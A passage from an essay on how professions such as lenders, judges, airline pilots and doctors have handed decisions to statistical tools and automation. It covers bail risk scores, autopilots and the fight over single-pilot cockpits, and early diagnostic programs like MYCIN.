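This ranking was the opinion of two frustrated advocates and did not come from a survey of clinicians. Later laboratory experiments examined distrust of algorithms more directly. If ignorance had been the main obstacle, better-informed professions should have delegated prediction sooner, but an example in Grove and Meehl's own paper doesn't fit that explanation well. When an insurance company's examining physician disagrees with a strong actuarial finding, the company follows the finding. These physicians presumably had the same education as others, but they didn't make the final decision, and the company would lose money if it got the price wrong.

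### Lenders

Lending, like insurance, came to rely on statistical prediction. Loan officers used to rely on interviews, paperwork and what they knew of an applicant's reputation. A credit score uses someone's record of borrowing and repayment to estimate the risk of missed payments. In the mid-1990s Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that buy mortgages from American lenders, introduced programs that assess a whole application automatically. Software now makes or shapes most routine lending decisions. For example, it advises the underwriters of USDA-backed mortgages and approves most of Upstart's loans by itself.

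Bank executives decided to replace loan officers' judgment with credit scores, and companies that bought mortgages could tell lenders what evidence they would accept. Loan officers were employees, and no licence reserved the lending decision for them. They may have been as confident as psychologists in their ability to read people, but the banks did not need their consent.

The organisations that chose the tools also had a direct stake in their accuracy, because when a borrower stopped paying, the loss fell on the lender or on whoever had bought or insured the loan. Lenders that sell their loans have less incentive to judge the risk of each one accurately, but they have to satisfy buyers who want evidence of that risk.

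Lenders could also find out quickly whether a score worked. A missed payment shows up within weeks and is easy to verify, and a bank with thousands of loans can compare default rates at each score within a few years. The bank can also check whether the exceptions its loan officers requested turned out better or worse than the score predicted, which is the test Grove and Meehl wanted for clinicians. A bank doesn't learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, but it can partly fill this gap by lending small sums to some of them as an experiment.

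A lender mainly wants to know whether a loan will be profitable, so a prediction of repayment is nearly enough to decide whether to make it. Courts have almost none of these advantages. Lenders gained them all at the same time, so we can't tell from the history of lending alone which mattered most.

### Judges and the Public Safety Assessment

Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. One common condition is cash bail, money that defendants lose if they don't return to court.

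The strongest evidence that an algorithm could make better bail decisions than judges comes from a study of New York City by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) describe in a review of the research in *Man and Machine*. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine learning model to predict misconduct before trial, mostly failure to appear in court. No one knows what jailed defendants would have done if released, but the courts assigned cases at random to judges, some of whom were more lenient than others. Defendants whom strict judges jailed resembled some whom lenient judges released, so the researchers used the outcomes of the second group to help estimate what the first would have done.

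Judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as those with a risk of 48%. They gave too much weight to the current charge, and tended to free high-risk people accused of something minor. In simulations, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Consistent with Goldberg's result, a model trained only to imitate the judges' decisions did better at reducing crime than the judges.

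These gains come from simulations of an algorithm that the judges did not have. Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Replacing those judges' decisions with the algorithm's where they made such errors was a clear improvement, but the benefit of replacing every decision depended on how one weighs jailing people against crime.

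The tools that courts use are much simpler and closer to Burgess's count. The most prominent is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which uses age and eight facts about criminal history. Its designers appear to have estimated a weight for each factor and rounded it to a whole number. Researchers measure such tools by the chance that they rate a randomly chosen person who reoffends as riskier than one who does not. Guessing would give 50%. Across studies of six pretrial tools, the figure ranged from 64% to 73%.

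A function counts as defended only if the machine matches the professional, so the tools' modest accuracy makes it hard to say whether bail is one. A sophisticated algorithm beat New York's judges on paper. But in the first randomised trial of the PSA, in Wisconsin, the tool's recommendations were wrong more often than the judges' own decisions, because it more often called for unnecessary cash bail. A judge in that court who ignored the tool may therefore have been right to distrust it.

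### What judges did with the scores

In bail and sentencing, the judge makes the decision after receiving the tool's recommendation, which is level 2. The history of these tools shows how much judges can affect outcomes by using their discretion.

Kentucky had used some kind of algorithm in pretrial decisions since the 1970s and made its use mandatory in 2011, hoping to reduce its jail population. According to The Intercept (2020), a 2018 study by the law professor Megan Stevenson found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared because, Stevenson said, "judges were going back to their prior ways."

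Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing statewide in 2002. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) examined tens of thousands of felony convictions from 2000 to 2004, before and after the change. Judges responded to the scores by giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but neither reoffending nor imprisonment fell detectably. An earlier version of the paper reports that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

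Much of the disagreement between judges and the tool in Virginia was about young defendants. The tool scored them as high risk because they are more likely to reoffend, while judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Judges reduced the tool's effect on young defendants but did not eliminate it. The Washington Informer reports that defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to go to prison or jail after the tool was adopted, and that their sentences grew 12% longer relative to those of older defendants.

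Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. *Man and Machine* summarises the result as fewer people in prison, shorter sentences and slightly more reoffending, and *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) adds that young defendants' sentences would have risen relative to others'. Whether the judges were wrong to override the tool therefore depends on what a sentence is meant to achieve. A clinician who overrides a diagnostic formula is usually trying to predict the same thing as the formula, but a judge may accept the tool's prediction and still think a 19-year-old deserves another chance.

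Judges in Virginia also departed from the recommendations in ways that gave Black defendants longer sentences, which may reflect bias.

Randomised trials avoid a weakness of studies that compare courts before and after a change, which cannot rule out that something else changed at the same time. In the Wisconsin trial, which covered 1,891 cases, researchers randomly decided whether the judge saw the PSA. Judges who saw it followed its recommendation 70% of the time, yet they made about as many errors as judges who did not see it.

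A larger trial in four Utah counties shows why the 70% figure is misleading. Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 cases there. Judges who had not seen the PSA's recommendations agreed with them in about 42% of cases, and judges who had seen them agreed in about 48%. A forecaster who looked only at the second figure would think that judges were letting the tool guide almost half their decisions, when seeing it had changed only about one in sixteen.

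Utah judges who saw the PSA set cash bail against its advice in 46.1% of all cases and released people against its advice in only 5.6%. One likely reason is that wrongly releasing someone has much worse consequences for the judge than wrongly jailing someone. If a person commits a crime after release, the victim, the police and perhaps the newspapers will know who released him, but no one finds out when a judge jails someone who would have stayed out of trouble. This can't be the whole explanation, because in Wisconsin the tool was harsher than the judges. The PSA calculates risk the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own rules for turning the scores into recommendations, so a high override rate may reflect disagreement with those local rules.

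Utah's judges made this first decision from a file, without a hearing, so they could not have been responding to a defendant's manner in court. They saw the charges, a short sworn statement from the arresting officer and whatever criminal record they looked up. They might still have noticed something useful in the officer's statement. Among defendants for whom the PSA would have recommended release, but whose judges did not see it, 14.0% of those given cash bail were rearrested within two years, compared with 9.8% of those released. This fits the idea that judges can spot some real broken legs, but bail may itself affect whether people reoffend, and Imai and colleagues caution against drawing conclusions from such raw comparisons.

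A study by Victoria Angelova and colleagues (2025), also covered in *Man and Machine*, is closer to the test that Grove and Meehl asked for. Some of the 62 judges did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people whose cases involved aggravating circumstances or violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the algorithm often jailed defendants for having an out-of-state address, which predicts little. A court that kept records could therefore learn which judges should override the algorithm. A bank would do this routinely, but a court would have to audit judges whose independence the law protects.

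Legal scholars worried that judges would come to approve whatever the tool recommended, turning level 2 into level 3 without anyone deciding to. The evidence so far suggests the opposite, since reliance on the scores faded in both Kentucky and Virginia. In Harris County, Texas, a federal judge found that judges departed from recommendations to release defendants as much as 66% of the time, according to *Judging Risk*.

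### Where risk scores stand now

Courts have kept the tools even though judges often ignore them. As of June 2026, dozens of US jurisdictions give judges the PSA, and Stevenson and Doleac's August 2023 list of states that use risk assessment in sentencing includes Alabama, Colorado, Idaho and Oregon. Machine learning is still rare. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one machine-learning system in use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. They conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, blame part of the disappointing record on how jurisdictions have introduced the tools.

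Opposition to the scores has also come from outside the courts. Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) reported in *Machine Bias* that software used across the United States to predict future crime was biased against Black people, which made the fairness of risk scores a public issue. Researchers have since shown that if two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once. A better algorithm won't settle the dispute over fairness, because people have to choose which definition they care about.

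In 2018 California's legislature voted to replace cash bail with a system based on assessments of each defendant's risk. The bail industry forced a referendum, and in November 2020 voters rejected the law. The vote doesn't show how many Californians would have accepted risk assessment by itself, because the ballot combined it with ending cash bail in a single question. Some voters wanted to keep cash bail, while some civil rights groups wanted to abolish it but opposed the law because they distrusted the scores.

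## Autopilots and the shrinking airline crew

Airline pilots have handed over far more of their work than judges, who mostly went on deciding as before when they received risk scores. On a long flight an autopilot now does nearly all the steering, and two people run a cockpit that held up to five in the 1950s. Pilots' unions opposed only some of these changes, but they are now fighting a proposal that would leave one pilot alone at the controls.

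### How five people became two

In 1914 the American inventor Lawrence Sperry flew past the judges of a safety competition near Paris with his hands in the air while his mechanic climbed out on a wing. His aircraft carried gyroscopes, spinning wheels that keep pointing the same way when the aircraft tilts. A device used them to measure the tilt and moved the control surfaces to cancel it. The pilot still took off, landed, chose the course and reset the gyroscopes when they drifted.

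Even this simple machine could do the work of a second person. In 1931 Wiley Post flew around the world with a navigator, Harold Gatty. Two years later he went alone, navigating while an autopilot flew, and finished about 21 hours faster.

The crew of a large airliner in the 1950s typically included a captain, a co-pilot, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator, according to Whitley (2022), in *Airlines want you to get comfortable with flying without a co-pilot*. Radio operators sent and read long-distance messages in Morse code, which took training. Once voice radio worked over long distances, pilots could talk to the ground themselves, so airlines dropped the radio operator without automating the task.

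Machines replaced the navigator, who worked out the aircraft's position over oceans by measuring the angles of stars. An inertial navigation system tracks position from a known starting point by measuring the aircraft's accelerations, adding them up to get its speed, and adding up the speeds to get the distance travelled. Airways, an aviation magazine, credits systems such as the Delco Carousel on the Boeing 747 with ending the navigator's job.

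Pilots still had to enter the route and set the autopilot to follow it. In 1983 the crew of Korean Air Lines Flight 007 apparently left the autopilot holding a compass heading instead of following the inertial navigation system. The aircraft strayed into Soviet airspace, where a fighter shot it down and killed all 269 people on board. The inertial system could calculate the aircraft's position, but no one in the cockpit any longer had the full-time job of checking that position against the route.

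Automatic landing developed largely in Britain, where fog often closed airports. Radio beams from the runway mark the correct path down. The landing system steers along them, measures the aircraft's height by radio and raises the nose just before touchdown. In June 1965 a British European Airways Trident made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers on board.

Pilots decide whether to use automatic landing, watch it, and abandon the landing if something looks wrong. In the thickest fog they have to use it because they cannot see the runway in time to land by hand. In good weather they make most landings themselves, partly for practice and partly because automatic landing has tighter wind limits and needs protected equipment on the ground. Landing is surely one of the tasks pilots take most pride in, so the identity explanation would predict stronger resistance than automatic landing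 met. Pilots may have resisted less because they could usually choose when to use it.

The flight engineer watched the engines, fuel, electrical power, hydraulics and cabin pressure on a separate panel. Manufacturers gradually built systems that regulated themselves, and by the early 1980s computers monitored the sensors and displayed only the faults that needed attention. Pilots took over the remaining work, mainly deciding how to respond to a fault and working through the checklist.

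### The fight over the third seat

Two disputes arose over the flight engineer's seat. When jets arrived, the pilots' union wanted a qualified pilot in the seat, and the flight engineers' union wanted to keep it for its own members. A strike by engineers in February 1961 grounded several airlines. A government commission recommended three-person crews and pilot training for engineers, and over the following years US airlines increasingly gave the seat to junior pilots. Automation did not yet threaten the job. This first dispute fits Abbott's view that professions defend their work mainly against one another.

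The second dispute was about whether the cockpit needed a third crew member. Until 1965 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required a flight engineer on new airliners above 80,000 pounds. It then began to judge each design by the crew's workload and approved the Boeing 737 for a cockpit crew of two. Pilots at United Airlines nevertheless bargained successfully for a third crew member on the 737.

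In 1980 the FAA approved a larger version of the DC-9 for two pilots, and Boeing was about to launch the 757 and 767. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, threatened a nationwide stoppage. In March 1981 President Reagan appointed a three-member task force led by John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, and the union agreed to accept its verdict.

ALPA argued that a third crew member would look out for other aircraft in crowded skies, share the work when something broke, and help if a pilot fell ill. Manufacturers and airlines replied that new cockpits required less work than old ones, and that two-person jets had been flying safely for about 15 years. The task force compared accident records, reviewed workload studies and heard testimony. In July 1981 it concluded that safety did not justify a third crew member. ALPA accepted the result, and Boeing converted the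 767s it had already started building with three-person cockpits.

Two-person jets mostly flew short routes, so the accident comparison was not a controlled experiment. This difference should have made the two-person jets look worse, because short routes involve more take-offs and landings, the riskiest parts of a flight. An extra crew member also doesn't always help a crew notice problems. In 1972 the three crew members of an Eastern Air Lines jet were so absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light that they didn't notice the autopilot was no longer holding altitude until the aircraft was about to hit the ground.

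Ansett, an Australian airline, flew the 767 with three people in the cockpit for years, while other airlines flew it with two. Ansett kept its flight engineers because of an agreement with its unions, not because the aircraft needed them.

Accident rates kept falling after two-person crews became standard, so ALPA's warning looks mistaken in hindsight. Some of the decline came from later inventions, including one that automated the third crew member's job of watching for other aircraft.

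### An instruction that pilots must follow

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) sends radio queries to nearby aircraft. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and the reply includes the other aircraft's altitude. The time left before the aircraft meet is roughly

distance ÷ closing speed

Two jets 17.5 kilometres apart, flying head-on at 250 metres per second each, will meet in 35 seconds. At cruising altitude, that is about when TCAS goes from warning of traffic to instructing the crew to climb or descend. The systems on the two aircraft coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

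On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev carrying mostly schoolchildren and a DHL cargo jet were approaching each other at the same height over southern Germany. The controller in Zurich, who was handling two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL crew followed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had advised. The aircraft collided near the town of Überlingen, and all 71 people on board died.

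German investigators found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. In 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN body that sets aviation standards, made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS instruction even when a controller says the opposite, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

This is level 3 delegation of a decision on which hundreds of lives can depend, and pilots have very little room to veto it. They have no time to check the instruction, and wrongly overriding TCAS can turn two safe manoeuvres into a collision, whereas a clinician who wrongly overrides a formula usually loses one correct prediction.

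Pilots also had less to lose than controllers. A TCAS instruction overrides the controller's for half a minute, but the pilots normally still fly the manoeuvre and remain in charge of the aircraft. However, some autopilots can now fly the manoeuvre themselves.

Overriding automation makes more sense when a crew has time and can see that the machine's information is wrong. In 2010 an engine exploded on a Qantas A380 and cut hundreds of cables. *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the automated advice included moving fuel from undamaged tanks into damaged ones. The crew ignored it and landed safely with all 469 people.

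### One pilot at the controls

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed reducing the cockpit crew again, at first for only part of a flight. Two pilots would take off and land together, but in cruise one would rest while the other flew alone. The industry calls this extended minimum crew operations, or eMCO. A later stage, single-pilot operations (SiPO), would put just one pilot on the aircraft.

Long-haul flights often carry a third pilot so the crew can take turns resting. Airbus told Whitley it was studying whether two pilots could safely replace three on such flights, which would save money and ease pilot shortages. Boeing's president for Southeast Asia, Alexander Feldman, said that the technology for single-pilot flights already existed and that the psychological barriers were probably harder to overcome, in effect describing the second pilot as a defended function.

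Forecasts at the time were optimistic. In 2022 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said that flights with a lone pilot in cruise could start in 2027, but that aircraft able to land themselves if the pilot collapsed were unlikely until well after 2030. ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, has recalled talk of an Airbus A350 flying with a reduced crew by 2026.

EASA commissioned a study, led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre, on whether one pilot in cruise could be as safe as two. Researchers surveyed pilots, reviewed earlier work and ran experiments in A320 and A350 simulators, with rest periods of about two and a half hours. EASA concluded in 2025 that equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" with current cockpits. It listed five concerns: detecting an incapacitated pilot, fatigue and drowsiness, sleep inertia (grogginess after waking), cross-checks, and physiological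 needs.

A co-pilot is good at noticing when the other pilot is incapacitated. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) cite an older simulation in which pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. They found no instrument that could detect every kind of incapacitation, and they doubted that pilots would accept intrusive sensors.

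Past accidents show how much a second pilot matters when the first is incapacitated. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025) quote US accident data for 1980 to 1989 in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*. On charter and other on-demand flights, 32 incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 incapacitations, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Accident data may leave out charter pilots who recovered in time, but the contrast is still large.

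Aviation doctors use a "1% rule" to set medical limits for pilots, and the arithmetic behind it shows how good a replacement for the second pilot would have to be. The rule accepts a 1% chance per year that a pilot becomes incapacitated. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is about one in a million per hour. With two pilots, the calculation assumes that only the tenth of a flight closest to the ground is dangerous, and that the second pilot fails to save the aircraft in one in 100 of those cases:

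0.000001 × 0.1 × 0.01 = one fatal accident per billion hours

Without a second pilot or an automatic substitute, the risk would be about one in a million, a thousand times higher. A machine replacing the second pilot for the whole flight could therefore fail in at most one in a thousand incapacitations. The requirement for cruise alone is easier to meet, because an autopilot can hold the aircraft steady while an alarm wakes the resting pilot. But something still has to detect the problem and trigger the alarm.

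In the simulator, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the period with one pilot at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Fatigue is also common with two pilots at the controls. Daleo (2026), in *Survey*, reports that more than three-quarters of about 7,200 pilots surveyed by the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' union, had experienced "microsleeps". Airbus could cite this to argue for giving pilots more rest, while the union could cite it to argue against ever leaving one pilot alone at the controls.

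Sleep inertia can last up to 35 minutes, so a pilot who has just woken may be a poor backup in an emergency. The experiments detected no effect on how crews handled an engine fire, but few crews took part. Most participants found it hard to keep to a fixed recovery period before resuming work, especially when the captain had been asleep. In a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has roughly 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness, and a sleeping pilot would have to wake up and put on a mask in that time.

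Cross-checks are hard to replace because a colleague can question almost any decision, including ones that no designer anticipated. One pilot flying alone in the simulator chose the wrong diversion airport during a medical emergency in the cabin. The mistake went uncorrected until the other pilot came back and they went through the options together.

The main physiological concern is that a lone pilot could not leave the seat to use the toilet. Healthy pilots go a little over two hours between visits on average, which is less than the planned rest period.

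The study behind EASA's conclusion found problems that any system for detecting incapacitation or supporting a lone pilot would have to solve. The researchers did not test a finished system, and they could not judge whether the manufacturers' systems would work because the manufacturers gave them no details of how the new cockpits would perform these functions.

Rutten and colleagues also expected no economic benefit as long as limits on pilots' working hours stayed the same. The manufacturers' plan to replace three pilots with two on longer flights seems to depend on relaxing those limits. Pilots' unions could therefore prevent the benefit by keeping the limits in place, even if they didn't stop the technology.

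### The campaign for two pilots

ALPA and two international pilots' organisations launched a campaign called Safety Starts with 2 in June 2023. Francis (2025) reports in *RCO Update*, an article for ALPA, that 190 members of the US House of Representatives and 35 senators signed letters supporting a two-pilot minimum. The union also got language into a spending bill to keep federal money out of projects to reduce airline crews. When ICAO's member states met in 2025, supporters of reduced crews did not put forward a paper on the idea.

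*Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, a paper for that meeting by organisations representing pilots (IFALPA), transport workers (ITF) and air traffic controllers (IFATCA), argued that the idea was based on economics and solved no safety problem. It also argued that junior pilots learn by flying beside experienced ones, and that long periods alone would weaken this training just as many senior pilots retire.

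EASA's contractors dropped plans for a LinkedIn account, stopped promoting the project's website and stayed away from public conferences because the subject was so sensitive, according to Ferraiuolo's *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (2025). They consulted both pilots' organisations and manufacturers, and nothing in the report suggests that either group dictated the findings.

EASA has since shifted its rulemaking towards a "smart cockpit" that helps two pilots. It has not ruled out smaller crews if the new systems are proven in normal service. Dubois, in *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe*, expects some of Airbus's automation projects to remain at the research stage for years. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that companies demonstrated AI cockpit systems in Cologne in September 2026 and that EASA was preparing specific requirements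 for AI in aviation.

The campaign is still growing. In *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, published on 6 December 2026, the International Transport Workers' Federation announced that it had joined, bringing in unions of cabin crew, ground staff and engineers. Manufacturers have no regulator willing to write the rules, so the 2027 date is no longer realistic. There seems to be about a 3% chance that by the end of 2030 any airline under EASA's rules will have carried passengers with a lone pilot in cruise, other than during the short naps and breaks already allowed.

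### Safety engineering or self-protection

Several facts make the unions' safety argument look self-serving. ALPA said in 1981 that removing a crew member would be dangerous, and it was wrong. It now promises to oppose smaller crews "in all forms, in all venues", which leaves little room for evidence to change its position. ITF's *Safety Starts With 2* also warns of job losses across the industry: "Today the cockpit. Tomorrow the cabin, the ramp, the tower."

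Those motives do not make the argument wrong. Cutting the crew from three to two left a human backup, which cutting it to one would remove. Even EASA, which had been preparing rules for smaller crews, found that it could not show equal safety. Regulators already accept one pilot on some small jets, and Rutten and colleagues explain that large aircraft need two partly because a crash would kill many more people. A safety rule that nobody's self-image had influenced would make the same distinction.

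Regulators have also restricted solo flying in small jets. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew exemptions that let pilots fly certain Cessna Citation jets alone, after a review found "widespread noncompliance" with the training conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*). A month later the head of the FAA was open to finding another way to let pilots fly them alone (Daleo, 2026, *FAA Weighs Restoring Citation Single-Pilot Operations*).

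Identity seems the weakest of the possible motives for keeping a second pilot. Pilots have given up most of the steering to autopilots, and some of the most admired pilots in history flew alone. Having a colleague in the next seat isn't obviously part of being a pilot, though it matters a great deal for jobs, training and safety. Strictly, the second pilot isn't yet a defended function, since no test has shown that a machine can do everything the second pilot does.

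Accident statistics cannot show in advance whether airliners can fly safely with one pilot. If a new kind of operation runs for N hours without an accident, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true accident rate is below about 3 ÷ N per hour. Showing that the rate is below one accident per 10 million hours would therefore take about 30 million accident-free hours. Regulators would have to permit single-pilot flights to collect those hours, so a regulator who required the record first would never approve them.

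A better test could start with airlines running an incapacitation detector on ordinary two-pilot flights, without showing the crew its output. They could then compare its alarms with what each pilot noticed about the other. In the survey for the European study, pilots reported noticing a colleague's subtle incapacitation, including severe fatigue, about twice per 1,000 flight hours. If that figure is right, 500,000 hours would yield about 1,000 cases. Researchers could test cross-checking in simulators by giving the same emergencies to pairs of pilots and to lone pilots with the new system.

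EASA, the manufacturers and the unions would have to agree on the passing score before seeing any results. If the system failed, the safety argument would have held up. If it passed and the unions still refused, airlines could guarantee pilots' jobs and pay, as in the test for financial advisers, to try to learn whether pilots were protecting their income or their professional identity. Pilots might also refuse because they distrusted the test or worried about who would train the next generation.

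## Diagnostic and treatment machines in medicine

Pilots still fly in pairs partly because nobody has shown that a machine can do everything the second pilot does. In medicine, some programs matched specialists in tests half a century ago, but doctors hardly used them. Meanwhile, laboratories quietly handed other diagnostic work to machines, and few patients know this.

### Early programs that did well and went unused

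In 1971 the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues tested a diagnostic program on 304 patients who came to a Leeds hospital with sudden abdominal pain. Hasman notes in a later commentary that they chose this complaint deliberately. It is common, all but eight of the patients had one of seven conditions, and an operation often quickly showed which diagnosis was right.

A doctor examined each patient, and the researchers entered the findings into a computer. The program compared them with records of earlier patients using Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities. For any two conditions A and B,

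odds after a symptom = odds before × (share of A patients with it ÷ share of B patients with it)

Of the Leeds patients, 28% had appendicitis and 49% had pain that needed no surgery, so the odds of appendicitis against harmless pain started at 28 to 49. If the pain moves to the lower right side in 70% of appendicitis cases and 20% of harmless ones (invented figures), this symptom multiplies the odds by 3.5, raising them to 98 to 49, or 2 to 1. The program adjusted the odds this way for every finding and then gave a probability for each condition.

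The program's most probable diagnosis was right for 279 patients (91.8%). The most senior doctor who saw each patient, without seeing the program's output, was right for 242 (79.6%). Senior doctors diagnosed appendicitis in 27 people whose pain was harmless, and the program did so in 6. The program used only a mid-ranking surgeon's observations, so the surgeons had observed enough to diagnose more accurately than they did, as had the psychiatrists in the electroshock study.

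Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tested a diagnostic program in eight hospitals with over 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. The first doctor to see a patient made the right diagnosis in 45.6% of cases before the hospitals installed it and 65.3% afterwards. The share of inflamed appendices that burst before surgeons removed them fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Other changes in the hospitals may have contributed. When doctors used only a structured form for recording symptoms, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%, and adding the computer raised it to 64.8%. More than half of the gain therefore came from the form, which reminded junior doctors what to ask.

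Of the 76 users who answered a survey, only four disapproved of the system on principle, and nearly all wanted hospitals to make it more widely available. Their main complaint was the time it took on a busy shift. Doctors ran the computer themselves in 44.5% of the cases where the trial encouraged them to, and research assistants ran it in another 30%. Adams and colleagues estimated that the savings far exceeded the costs and recommended wider use, but the program never became routine in Britain's National Health Service. Using it took junior doctors extra time, while the savings in beds and operations went to the hospital.

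MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the cause. It contained several hundred if-then rules, each with a number for how strongly the findings supported a conclusion. For example, a week of headaches before admission counted towards tuberculous meningitis. If two rules supported the same organism with certainties x and y, the program combined them as

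x + y × (1 − x)

so 0.4 and 0.3 made 0.58. More evidence raised the total but could never push it above 1.

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues gave ten difficult meningitis cases to MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. Eight experts from other institutions rated their prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing that a computer had produced some of them. They judged 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the specialists and 30% for the student. The best specialist scored 62.5%, only two ratings out of 80 behind MYCIN. The study supports the claim that MYCIN was about as good as Stanford's specialists, but ten cases are too few to show that it was better. The experts rejected over 40% of what the specialists prescribed,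 which shows how much experts disagreed.

Doctors never used MYCIN in practice. The usual explanation is that someone had to type in all the patient's details by hand. An author quoted in Interweave Consulting (2017) finds this unsatisfying, because software can now take such details from electronic records. But that is not so easy, because separate records may not share the same terminology, as Scientific American points out in an article that quotes MYCIN's main developer, Edward Shortliffe.

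Upkeep was another obstacle. Yu and colleagues credited part of MYCIN's score to frequent updates from new journal articles and from a working infectious-diseases department. A hospital that installed the program would have had to keep paying for such updates or accept increasingly outdated advice. *Anticipating the Second Decade* listed fitting decision aids into doctors' hectic schedules among the field's unsolved problems.

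Both programs worked at level 2, so doctors could ignore them without risking their own authority. That makes the programs poor evidence of a defended function. By the tax adviser's calculation, they were too much trouble for the doctors who had to operate them.

### Blood counts, heart traces and cervical smears

Until the 1950s, laboratory workers counted blood cells through a microscope. In 1953 the American engineer Wallace Coulter patented a machine that draws diluted blood through a tiny hole with an electric current running through it. Each cell briefly blocks part of the current, and the size of the change shows the size of the cell.

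The machine's advantage came partly from counting more cells. Chance alone typically makes a count of N cells vary by a fraction of about 1 ÷ √N, which is 5% for a person who counts 400 cells and 0.5% for a machine that counts 40,000. Later machines also sorted white blood cells by type. In many laboratories today, software releases results that fall within set limits, and a technologist looks only at the ones it flags. Unflagged blood counts have therefore reached level 4, but a doctor still interprets them for the patient.

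Computer-read electrocardiograms have stopped at level 2. An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity as a trace. The machine measures the intervals between waves and usually prints a suggested diagnosis, which a doctor is supposed to confirm. Doctors have good reason to check, because the programs are much better at recognising a normal rhythm than at naming an abnormal one. American doctors also have a financial reason, since insurers pay them a small separate fee for the interpretation.

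Yet people trust a machine with a far more urgent reading of the same signal. The automated defibrillators in airports and gyms analyse the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and decide whether to allow a shock. On most models a bystander must press a button to deliver the shock, but the button works only if the machine has advised one. A cardiologist could not arrive in time, just as a pilot has no time to check a collision-avoidance instruction. So high stakes don't always keep people in charge of a decision, and may even lead them to delegate it when minutes matter.

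Among image-reading tasks, cervical screening went furthest in delegating work to machines. In a Pap smear, a screener searches a slide of cells for signs of cancer. Most slides are normal, and tired screeners miss things. In 1987 a newspaper exposed overworked laboratories in the United States, and the missed cases became a scandal. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed laboratories to use a scanner called AutoPap to rank slides by how suspicious they looked and to file up to a quarter of them with no human review. The filed slides reached level 4, and people continued to read the rest.

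A better test then removed much of the task. England's screening programme, for example, now tests each sample for the virus that causes most cervical cancers, and a person examines the cells only if the virus is present. A forecaster in 1998 predicting the share of slides that machines would read by 2020 would have missed that laboratories would stop preparing most slides. Airlines stopped employing radio operators for a similar reason.

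In all three cases, machines took over routine work from technicians, whose supervisors or employers chose the equipment. Doctors kept the abnormal cases and the diagnosis, as Abbott's theory predicts. The task explanation also fits these facts, because a laboratory can easily check a cell count by running the sample again.

### Sedasys

Sedasys threatened a much better paid group. Most American patients want sedation for a colonoscopy, in which a gastroenterologist passes a camera through the bowel. A nurse can give midazolam and an opioid under the gastroenterologist's direction, but these wear off slowly. Propofol acts quickly and wears off within minutes, but too much can stop a patient's breathing, and its US label restricts its use to clinicians trained in general anaesthesia.

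Johnson & Johnson began work in 2000 on a machine that would let a nurse give propofol without an anaesthesiologist in the room. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) explains how it worked. A clinician entered a dose rate, and the machine calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight. It monitored oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and repeatedly prompted the patient to squeeze a handset. If blood oxygen fell to 92%, the machine paused the drug and later resumed it at a lower rate. If breathing stopped for too long, it cut off the drug until a clinician restarted it.

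The machine could lower the dose by itself, but only a doctor or nurse could raise it. Lowering the dose was a level 3 decision, because a clinician could still order an extra dose during an alarm.

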